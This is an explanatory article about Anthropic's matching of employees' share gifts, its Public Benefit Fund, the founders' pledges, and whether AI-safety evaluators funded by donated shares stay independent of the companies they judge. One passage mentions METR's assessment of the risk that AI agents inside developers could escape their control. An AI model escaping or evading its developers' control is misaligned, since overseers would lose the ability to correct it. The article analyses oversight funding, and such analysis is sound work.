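The clearest gains come from unclaimed matches. About 37% of NVIDIA's employees took part in its giving and volunteering programme in the 2026 fiscal year. Some of the others probably donated without telling the company. If a charity finds such a donor and persuades her to file a claim before the company's deadline, it gets a second gift without asking her to give more.

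## Anthropic's matching of employees' share gifts

Anthropic limits its match to a fraction of each employee's shares instead of a fixed sum, so the value of the company's gift rises and falls with its share price. Microsoft, by contrast, matches at most $15,000 a year for each employee. At Anthropic's share price in late November 2026, the company could give more than $13 million to match one early employee's gifts.

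The programme has existed since Anthropic began in 2021. About half of the staff take part, according to a company statement in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so roughly 2,650 participate.

### The terms

When an employee pledges some of her shares to charity, Anthropic promises to add shares of its own, at one of two ratios depending on when she joined. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, takes these ratios from plan documents that Anthropic filed before it went public.

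| Who | Company shares for each share pledged | Part of the employee's equity that Anthropic will match | Most that Anthropic adds if she owns 100 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who joined by the end of 2024 | 3 | Up to half | 150 |
| Staff who joined later | 1 | Up to a quarter | 25 |
| Founders | Not eligible | – | – |

The company's maximum gift is six times as large for an employee who joined by the end of 2024 as for a later hire with the same number of shares. Anthropic reduced the terms only for new staff, and people who already had the three-to-one match kept it.

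Anthropic advertised the match in its job listings in 2022, so it was part of the pay offer. The match would have appealed most to candidates who already wanted to give away much of what they earned. The high participation rate may partly reflect whom Anthropic hired, so it does not show that the match made people more generous.

### A worked example

Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November 2026. The table shows what happens at that price if two employees, each with 100,000 shares, pledge as much as the company will match.

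| | Early employee | Later hire |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges | 50,000 shares ($4.4 million) | 25,000 shares ($2.2 million) |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares ($13.1 million) | 25,000 shares ($2.2 million) |
| Charity gets | 200,000 shares ($17.5 million) | 50,000 shares ($4.4 million) |
| Employee keeps | 50,000 shares ($4.4 million) | 75,000 shares ($6.6 million) |

The early employee gives twice as many shares as the later hire, and charity gets four times as many.

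These values can change quickly. When trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 a share, the early employee's pledge and match were worth $22.3 million. By the close of the third day, their value had fallen by $4.8 million, before any charity could have sold a share.

Tax relief further reduces the gift's cost to the employee. In the earlier example, a donor who gave away $100,000 in shares was $47,000 worse off than if she had sold them and kept the money. With a three-to-one match, charity gets $400,000, so each dollar for charity costs her about 12 cents. For a later hire, the cost is about 24 cents.

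Many employees will pay somewhat more than this, because the yearly limit of 30% of income will keep them from using the whole deduction. The early employee can carry the excess forward for five years, but she would need about $14.6 million of income over the six years to deduct her full $4.4 million, and the shares she keeps are worth only $4.4 million. Her salary and any share awards taxed as pay would add to her income. Even with no deduction at all, she would give up only the $82,000 she could have kept from selling $100,000 in shares, or about 21 cents for each dollar that charity gets.

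### Shares without votes

Pollard reports that Anthropic makes its side of the match in Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before going public, these shares carry no vote but otherwise have the same rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity should be able to sell them at about the market price.

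An organization that receives matched shares has no say in Anthropic while it holds them. A group that studies AI risk, for example, could not use them to vote for a resolution asking the company to slow down.

Charities probably lose little by not having a vote, because ordinary shareholders have limited power at Anthropic. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally chooses most of the board.

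### From a pledge to a grant

Before an operating charity can spend any of this money, the lockup has to end, the employee has to donate her shares and Anthropic has to match them with its own. Someone then has to sell the shares. If they went into a donor-advised fund, the employee also has to recommend a grant.

The lockup lasts up to 180 days for most holders, until about mid-May 2027. It could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results for that year. Until it ends, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares.

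Anthropic works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy. Such a fund suits an employee who wants to give soon but has not chosen a charity. If Anthropic's matching shares go into the same fund, the early employee in the example will recommend how to spend $17.5 million after giving $4.4 million herself.

At $87.64 a share, the pledged and matched shares were together worth roughly $70 billion. If all of them went into donor-advised funds, they would add about a quarter to the $282.9 billion that such funds held in the United States in 2023.

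A transfer to a donor-advised fund is permanent, but Canelakes does not explain whether an employee who has pledged shares may change her mind before transferring them. The early employee would gain $4.4 million before tax by withdrawing her pledge, and charity would lose four times as much. She might be tempted if she left the company on bad terms, or if the share price fell so far that the half she had kept no longer covered her plans. Anthropic has set shares aside for existing pledges, which suggests that it expects most staff to keep them. But a charity would be unwise to hire people on the basis of a pledge without knowing its terms.

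Selling the donated shares could also lower their price. Staff have pledged an estimated 240 million shares, and the match brings the total to about 800 million. Charities and donor-advised funds may therefore have almost as many shares to sell as the 980 million that Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold in the public offering. Vitalik Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency lost at least a third of its face value before the Future of Life Institute could use it. The loss on Anthropic's shares should be smaller because their market is much deeper than the market for memecoins, but employees and early investors will be free to sell at around the same time.

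### The totals

In the best-known estimate, the news site TechCrunch valued employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion, using a price of $95 a share. That is an average match of about 2.3 to 1. If the estimate is right, about 65% of the pledged shares get the three-to-one match and the rest get one-to-one.

The figure for the match is the more reliable of the two. According to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. At $95 each, those shares are worth a little over $52 billion.

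TechCrunch then estimated the pledges from the size of the reserve, so the $23 billion depends on its assumptions about who had pledged. The pledges would total about 183 million shares, worth $17 billion, if they all came from early staff, and 550 million shares, worth $52 billion, if they all came from later hires. The total is probably much nearer the low end, because early employees tend to own more shares and can have a larger part of them matched.

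Out of every 100 pledged shares, the 65 from early staff become 260 with the match, and the 35 from later hires become 70. People who joined by the end of 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller, would therefore choose where almost four-fifths of the money goes.

At $87.64 a share, the pledges come to about $21 billion and the match to about $49 billion. If current staff had made all the pledges, the average would be about $8 million. A few very early employees probably account for much of the total, and some pledges may have come from people who have since left.

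Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, less than an eighth of the $70 billion. If staff sent only 5% of their matched gifts to catastrophic-risk organisations over ten years, those organisations would get about $350 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's AI fund awarded in 2025.

### Who pays for the match

Anthropic can create the matching shares instead of spending cash. Its shareholders bear the cost, because each ends up owning a smaller part of the company. Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares in June 2026, counting those it had promised but not yet issued. Adding 550 million increases the total by about 3%. An investor who owned 1% of the company would own about 0.97% after the match, giving up about $31 million for every $1 billion invested.

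The founders and early investors bear much of this cost, as do employees who take no part in the programme. People who bought shares in the public offering could take the reserve into account when they decided what to pay, because the filing had already disclosed it. But they will share the cost of any pledges that staff have made since September.

Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a non-cash expense for this giving, which lowers reported profit without any money leaving the company. The expense may differ from what charities eventually get, since the value of a share can change greatly between the day the company records a gift and the day a charity sells it. At $87.64 each, the 550 million reserved shares were worth about $48 billion.

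Taxpayers will probably subsidize little of Anthropic's match. Corporations can deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of their taxable income, so Anthropic would need $480 billion in taxable income to deduct $48 billion in a single year. That income is more than seven times the annual revenue it was reportedly earning in August. It could deduct more by spreading the match over many years.

### Does the match add anything?

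Without the programme, the matching shares would almost certainly not have gone to charity. In that sense the match is more clearly counterfactual than a challenge match from a donor who planned to give the money away anyway. The company might have created a larger charitable fund instead, but it did not announce one until 2026, five years after the match began.

It is harder to know whether the high ratio persuades staff to give more of their own shares. In Karlan and List's experiment with fundraising letters, a three-to-one match raised no more than a one-to-one match. But those donors were considering small gifts to a political nonprofit, while an Anthropic employee may be considering giving away half her wealth.

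Anthropic has the records to test whether more generous matching leads more employees to pledge. People who joined in December 2024 are probably similar to those who joined a month later, but only the earlier group has each pledged share matched with three. If a much larger proportion of that group had pledged, the likely reason would be the higher ratio or the higher limit.

### The Public Benefit Fund

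Employees choose the charities in the matching programme, but Anthropic will choose the recipients of a separate, slightly larger pool of shares, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026 in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company based on the June share count. They were worth about $74 billion at $87.64 a share.

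For every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund, but it does not have to. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price of $83, so the first increase could come at $124.50. The fund's existing shares would then be worth about $105 billion, and the new ones would bring the total to nearly $150 billion.

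The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic says it chose this form so that it can switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

This form also lets Anthropic decide when to give. A private foundation with $74 billion would have to pay out about $3.7 billion a year, but the fund has no such minimum, and Anthropic has not announced a timetable. It has promised more detail about how it will govern the fund. The law generally lets the owner of such a company take the shares back, so the important question is what would stop a future board from doing so.

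Little in the announcement suggests that catastrophic-risk organisations will be the main recipients. Anthropic says it keeps its own AI safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. Its main example of a use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Faisal describes a $200 million study of AI and jobs as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic says in the announcement that it had already committed that money.

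### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The Associated Press valued the promised shares at $112 billion at the offering price, which implies about 1.35 billion shares. At $87.64 a share, those shares were worth about $118 billion. The founders would keep shares worth about $4 billion each on average.

The founders' pledges are the largest sum and the least certain. Canelakes reports that in the share filing Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, which are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when they will give, how large each gift will be or who will receive it. Their lockup is also longer than the staff's, lasting up to a year from 18 November 2026, although it may end earlier for some shares.

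Excluding founders from the match saves other shareholders a great deal. If Anthropic had matched half of the founders' shares at three to one, it would have owed about 2.5 billion more shares, over four times the number it reserved to match everyone else's gifts.

| | Shares | Value at $87.64 | Who chooses the recipients | What could stop the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million (estimate) | $21 billion | Each employee | Unclear whether staff can withdraw |
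| Anthropic's match | More than 550 million | $48–49 billion | Each employee | No gift from the employee, no match |
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $74 billion | Anthropic | Rules not yet published |
| Founders' pledges | About 1.35 billion (estimate) | $118 billion | Each founder | A founder's change of mind |

Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The table's rows add up to about 18% of the June share count. Pledges since September may explain part of the gap, or the company may have rounded up. Almost half of the 18% comes from the founders' revocable pledges.

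TechCrunch's total, which leaves out the founders, came to $156 billion at $95 a share and about $144 billion at $87.64. The lower figure is the paper value of shares that staff have promised or that Anthropic's own fund holds. It equals nearly a quarter of the $617 billion that charities received from Americans in 2025.

### OpenAI's foundation and its staff

At OpenAI, most of the charitable wealth belongs to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company and can appoint its board. Anthropic's arrangement is nearly the reverse, since the company owns its fund and the shares it gives to match employees' donations carry no vote.

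Olson compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's giving but mentions a match for employees' share gifts only at Anthropic. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has none, because the article is mainly about Anthropic's new fund. If OpenAI does not match share gifts, a gift of $4.4 million in shares from an employee there would bring charity a quarter of what the same gift from an early Anthropic employee would.

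OpenAI's staff may also find it harder to give shares at all. Private companies commonly restrict who may receive their shares, even as a gift, and OpenAI was still private when Anthropic announced its fund in October. An employee who has to wait for the company's permission can't time her gift to suit her taxes or the charity's needs. After a public listing and the end of any lockup, she could usually give whenever she liked.

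The foundation's board will decide how to use OpenAI's charitable stake, while thousands of Anthropic employees can each back a different charity. The employees may still make similar choices if they work together, read the same research and ask the same few advisers.

### Which causes staff favour

There seems to be no public breakdown of the charities Anthropic's employees have chosen. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from organisations that hope to receive the money.

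Olson reports that Anthropic's founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism. That makes gifts to AI safety likely, but people in the movement also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell about his 2009 donation, years before he co-founded Anthropic. Faisal lists GiveWell, Longview Philanthropy, AI safety research and global health among the likely recipients.

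Some nonprofits have already been in touch with Anthropic staff. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has met a couple of employees. He expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influenced many effective altruists, hopes the donations will have a large effect on extreme poverty. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says at least one founder also plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children.

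The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* predicts a large windfall for the movement as Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies go public. The pledges are large enough to make such a sum possible, but the share that will go to existential risk is still a guess. Early Anthropic staff will direct most of the matched money. They may care more about AI risk than later hires do, because they joined when the company was small and known chiefly for its concern about safety. But some may prefer to give to other causes because they already work on AI risk all day, or because they worry that a safety group would find it awkward to judge a company whose shares it holds.

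### What has moved so far

Faisal writes that none of the $156 billion has yet been given. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, told Pollard that people working in AI "are giving now". Both statements can be true, because staff can donate from salaries or earlier share sales while their pledged shares remain locked up. Nash has a business interest in encouraging donors to open accounts.

The company's cash gifts are much smaller, but it has begun paying them. Canelakes reports that in November 2026 the company promised Bay Area nonprofits $50 million through 2027, to be paid via a donor-advised fund run by the San Francisco Foundation. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. None of it came from the Public Benefit Fund.

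Other organisations are already preparing for the money. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected others to give much more to such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has arranged a larger supply of phones that cost about $15 each. It can use those phones even if the new donations are late. To prepare, a catastrophic-risk organisation has to hire researchers, and it must pay their salaries whether or not the shares arrive.

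## Whether organisations can judge the companies whose shares fund them

A group that tests Anthropic's models may soon pay its researchers with money from donated Anthropic shares. Those donations are worth more when the share price is higher, so the group gains when the company it judges does well. TNW, a technology news site, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

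Suppose an evaluator spends $5 million a year, $2 million of it from gifts of Anthropic shares. If Anthropic's share price fell 1% and didn't recover, the evaluator would lose about $20,000 a year, which is too little to tempt many people to soften a report. But the same fall would take about $700 million off the roughly $70 billion in shares that Anthropic and its staff have promised to charity. If 5% of that money was going to catastrophic-risk organisations, they would lose $35 million in total. A researcher who believes in the field's work might worry more about that loss than about her own group's budget.

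A group can sell donated shares as soon as it receives them, so that it doesn't lose money if the price later falls, but it may still hope for another gift next year. Groups that have never owned shares and groups that get Anthropic money through a grantmaking fund can have the same hope.

Donors have a similar conflict. One Anthropic employee wrote online that it is "still a source of bias" when the value of pledged money depends on the company's success. The employee has pledged half of their shares and calls the pledge legally binding, which suggests that at least some staff can't simply withdraw their pledges. They argued that their own shares add little to the bias, because colleagues who favour similar causes own far more. They also thought that social and professional surroundings distort people's judgement much more than shares do. They could not remember thinking about their shares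 when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

### Pressure, self-censorship and selection

The simplest way for a donor to weaken a critical group is to tell it to drop a finding or lose its next gift. Somebody at the group would probably object, and there might be an email recording the threat. No such case involving an Anthropic employee's gift seems to have become public, but most of the pledged shares are still under the lockup, so donors have had little opportunity to apply this pressure.

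Organisations may censor themselves even when no funder threatens them. A director who hopes for a gift in June may hold back a harsh report until July, or choose milder words. The clearest account of similar restraint concerns access to AI models, which testing groups need as much as money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. METR acknowledged that its reliance on good working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgements. It offered participants a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for contesting the redactions they wanted, and refrained from making some unflattering claims.

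METR takes no money from these companies, so stricter rules on gifts would not have removed this pressure. Outsiders know about the pressure only because METR chose to disclose it.

Donors' preferences can shape the field even if no group changes what it says, because the groups they like get money and grow while others stay small. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that nonprofits whose safety work makes Anthropic look responsible may receive a great deal of money. It predicts little for groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

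*Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises an essay from March 2026 that presents the funding as a cycle in which effective altruism sent people to work at AI companies, the companies made them rich, and their donations now go to organisations that evaluate the same companies. The essay's author acknowledges the objection that people are entitled to fund what they believe in, but replies that a group is captured once it could no longer publish findings that threaten its donors, even if it has no such findings at present. This definition is hard to apply, because outsiders cannot tell from a group's publications what else it would be willing to publish.

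The terms of Anthropic's match may also favour some groups over others, whatever the staff prefer. According to the employee quoted above, the match covers gifts to 501(c)(3) charities. If it covers nothing else, it puts 501(c)(4) groups that lobby for AI laws at the same kind of disadvantage as Microsoft's scheme does, but with far more money at stake. The employee now thinks the pledge may have been a mistake, because political giving might have done more good.

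### Would employees fund their employer's critics?

Anthropic's employees each choose their own charities, and they disagree with one another. Many of the early staff joined because they were afraid of AI, and some want outsiders to keep a check on the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, quit in September 2026 over safety concerns. Nolan reports that he spoke to the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

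A small critical group also needs few donors. PauseAI US projected a budget of $440,000 for 2026. Five of the roughly 2,650 employees in Anthropic's matching programme could cover that by giving $100,000 each. If the group qualifies for the three-to-one match, one early employee could cover the budget by giving $110,000 in shares.

This reply depends on employees making their own choices. Suppose 1,000 of them have $100,000 each to give, and 300 want to support critics of the company. The critics get $30 million if everyone gives separately, but they may get nothing if all 1,000 hand their money to a fund that follows the majority's view.

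Many employees may well give through funds. A person who works with large donors reports that most of the Anthropic staff they have talked to would rather find a fund manager they trust than assess charities themselves, partly because they work long hours. Someone objected that the existing AI funds coordinate closely, so relying on them would leave the decisions to a few dozen people with similar views. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and will probably be one of the two main vehicles for the new money.

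Coefficient Giving's leaders are sometimes critical of AI companies, including Anthropic. Alexander Berger told Semafor that with AI companies "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and Dustin Moskovitz has said that Anthropic should slow down. Coefficient Giving also prohibits its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, which should stop them from profiting from grant decisions. But if much of a fund's money came from Anthropic's staff, its managers would still have a reason to keep those donors happy.

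The March essay suggested ways to test the selection argument within five years. If the argument is right, Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the field as a whole. METR should also grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The essay's author would accept that the argument was wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

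The prediction about METR is a poor test because METR now refuses gifts from AI companies' employees, so slow growth could result from that policy rather than from donors avoiding METR. The prediction about groups that want binding limits is a better test, though donors might also pass over these groups because they doubt that campaigning works.

### The PauseAI US complaint

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, alleges that a major funder has already favoured Anthropic in this way. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause in AI development. She says she now knows it did this because its staff "serve Anthropic's interests", but she does not explain how she knows.

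Her suspicion is understandable, because in 2023 Moskovitz still owned Anthropic shares and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. These ties gave Open Philanthropy's leaders a conflict of interest, but they don't show that the conflict determined the outcome.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have answered the charge directly. A senior member of its AI team had earlier written that it rejects the vast majority of proposals, for many different reasons, and that most outside guesses about those reasons are wrong. The same person considered the leading AI companies' safety precautions inadequate and said that grantees regularly promote policies that nearly all of those companies seem to oppose. This makes loyalty to Anthropic a less likely motive but does not explain what happened to Elmore's proposal.

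Ordinary disagreement could explain it. One person who replied to Elmore thought people mainly differ over how well a pause movement would work and how much useful safety research can happen inside AI companies. Funders may also dislike her methods. The international PauseAI organisation has publicly cut ties with her group, and several commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* argue over whether her attacks on individuals' character help the cause.

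Someone in that discussion also claims that the Survival and Flourishing Fund blocked all funding for advocacy, including for the international group. But Elmore has named the fund among her supporters, along with the Future of Life Institute. The block may have come later, or the claim may be wrong. If the fund did support her, some of the money probably came from Jaan Tallinn, so owning Anthropic shares does not always stop a donor from funding people who want to halt AI.

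### Groups that have criticised a backer's company

Some groups have published harsh findings about their supporters' companies. Elon Musk was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, yet in both 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gave his company, xAI, a D. But his gift was ten years old by then, and the institute was funded largely by an endowment from Vitalik Buterin, so it could risk angering Musk. The case is better evidence that endowments protect independence than that groups needing a new grant every year would criticise their funders.

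The institute's treatment of Anthropic is a slightly better test, because Tallinn co-founded the institute and has invested in Anthropic. No company scored higher than Anthropic's C+ in those two editions. The institute's staff have still criticised Anthropic. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes one of them, Hamza Chaudhry, as saying he did "not have strong hopes" that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a key check on the company after the public offering.

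SaferAI, which rates how well 12 companies manage risk, gets most of its money from Tallinn, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher also sits on its advisory board and comments on its rating methods. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but its score has fallen from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. These details need checking because the article contradicts itself elsewhere. It gives $336 million as both Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety and its spending on all causes.

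If the account is right, SaferAI is willing to mark Anthropic down. Anthropic's top ranking might mean that it manages risk better than its competitors, or that the raters share its views. The institute's panel also put Anthropic first, but both groups have links to Tallinn, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A grader with no such links would be a better check.

These cases show that organisations with such ties can still criticise the companies, but they can't show how often the ties lead to silence, because a group that drops a criticism rarely announces it.

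### What drug research can teach

Medicine has much better evidence on this problem, since researchers can compare large numbers of studies with different sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined the results of 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

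The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Subtler choices can favour a product, such as comparing a drug with too low a dose of its rival or leaving disappointing results unpublished. Similarly, high-quality work by an AI evaluator does not rule out bias, because the evaluator could run every test properly and still choose tests that a donor's company is likely to pass.

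The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. A drug company often designs the study it pays for and controls the data, whereas an Anthropic employee who gives shares to a testing group normally does neither, which should make the bias smaller. But regulators require drug companies to run trials before selling a product, while AI companies have largely chosen which outsiders may test their unreleased models.

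It is also harder to tell which findings a donor would want. A failed trial is bad news for a drug's maker, but a report that an AI model can find thousands of security flaws may both alarm regulators and impress investors. A biased evaluator might therefore exaggerate a model's abilities instead of playing them down. Gifts from Anthropic's staff could also lead a group to be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too kind to Anthropic.

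Nobody has enough comparable evaluations to repeat the Cochrane analysis for AI. Several groups with different funders could do a small version by grading the same companies from the same information. If the groups that Anthropic's staff support gave Anthropic higher marks than the other groups did, that would be a warning sign.

### What donation policies cover

METR has tightened its donation rules as AI companies' employees have become richer. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it would accept gifts from these employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By March 2026 METR was refusing money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that its practice was generally even stricter. METR's *Why donate?* now rules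 out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

The words "at the direction of" seem to cover grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. METR may find this difficult to enforce, because it recommends that most donors use an online platform, which passes their gifts on in batches. METR therefore probably has to rely partly on donors' honesty.

The rule does not mention investors. METR accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from Tallinn. It also accepts money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, that employees of AI companies could give to. METR publishes a list of major supporters, so outsiders can at least see which funds to ask about.

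The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses contributions from companies that build or deploy advanced AI and, for now, personal donations from their employees. But Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and Longview has given to Tarbell. If Anthropic's staff give heavily to those two funders, their money could reach Tarbell anyway.

Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. This caused trouble in early 2025, when mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath, its mathematics test for AI, learned that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. Earlier disclosure would have let them consider OpenAI's role before deciding whether to take part, though it would not have made Epoch less dependent on OpenAI's money.

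PauseAI UK takes gifts from AI companies' employees but investigates large donors. Anyone who gives more than £10,000 must say where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the gift. The group applies similar checks to advisers who recommend gifts, because an influential adviser can matter as much as a donor. However, donors may stay anonymous to the public, so outsiders have to trust the board's decisions.

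Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. FAR.AI does limit revenue from AI developers, or from charities acting for them, to 10% of the total, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. The limit is part of its consulting policy, so it may not apply to donations.

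Anthropic's three-to-one match makes such limits hard to interpret, because three-quarters of each matched gift comes from the company. If FAR.AI had $9 million from other sources and counted matching shares towards its limit, early employees could give only about $350,000 before the company's match reached 10% of revenue. If FAR.AI instead counted the match as the employees' money, they could give any amount without reaching the limit.

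| Organisation or rule | Gifts from AI companies' employees | Gifts through donor-advised funds | Money through other intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses them | Seems to refuse them if an employee directs the gift | Accepts money from pooled funds |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses them for now | Unclear | Has accepted money from Coefficient Giving and Longview |
| Epoch AI | No known ban, and accepts money from the companies | No known ban | Accepts money from Coefficient Giving |
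| PauseAI UK | Accepts them, with checks above £10,000 | Asks large donors if they act for someone else | Checks advisers as well as donors |
| FAR.AI | No published rule | No published rule | 10% limit on revenue from charities acting for AI developers |
| Center for AI Safety, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published rule in March 2026 | None known | None known |
| Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers | Bars a financial interest in Anthropic, but unclear on gifts | Unclear | Unclear |

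The last row refers to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing dangerous AI. The February 2026 version recommends that leading developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews.

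A nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares clearly has a financial interest in the company. The case is less clear for a nonprofit that sold its donated shares last year, or one that only hopes for a gift. A strict definition of financial interest would disqualify many of the groups best able to review Anthropic, while a loose one would let a reviewer depend on the company's staff for most of its budget.

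Refusing the money is expensive. Barnes wrote that METR's growth depends on hiring excellent researchers, and that fundraising limits hiring because pay at AI companies has risen so fast. An early Anthropic employee who wanted to give METR $1 million in shares would have to take the gift and its $3 million match elsewhere, perhaps to an evaluator with looser rules. A donation policy can therefore protect one group from pressure, but funding across the field will still favour evaluators with looser rules unless donors with no stake in AI companies make up the difference.

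### OpenAI's subpoenas

Funding ties can also give a company a way to attack its critics. In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticised its plan to change its corporate structure. The nonprofits included the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53. OpenAI wanted to know who funded these groups and whether Musk was behind their criticism.

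Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that also demanded his private messages about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk had not funded them.

Musk's past donation to the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI some reason to ask about him. Calvin's messages about a state law had much less to do with the lawsuit. Whatever OpenAI intended, small groups, including some with no link to Musk, had to spend time and money on lawyers.

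A group that accepts gifts from Anthropic's staff has a real financial link to a competitor of OpenAI. If the group published a damaging report on OpenAI, the company could point to that link, and readers could fairly ask whether a competitor's shareholders had paid for the report. Transformer quotes an online warning that such groups could come to look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

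Organisations could answer many of these questions before anyone sent a subpoena by publishing a full list of their donors. But PauseAI UK says that much of the money it is offered comes only on condition of anonymity. One legitimate reason it gives is that donors who work for AI companies may fear retaliation from their employers.
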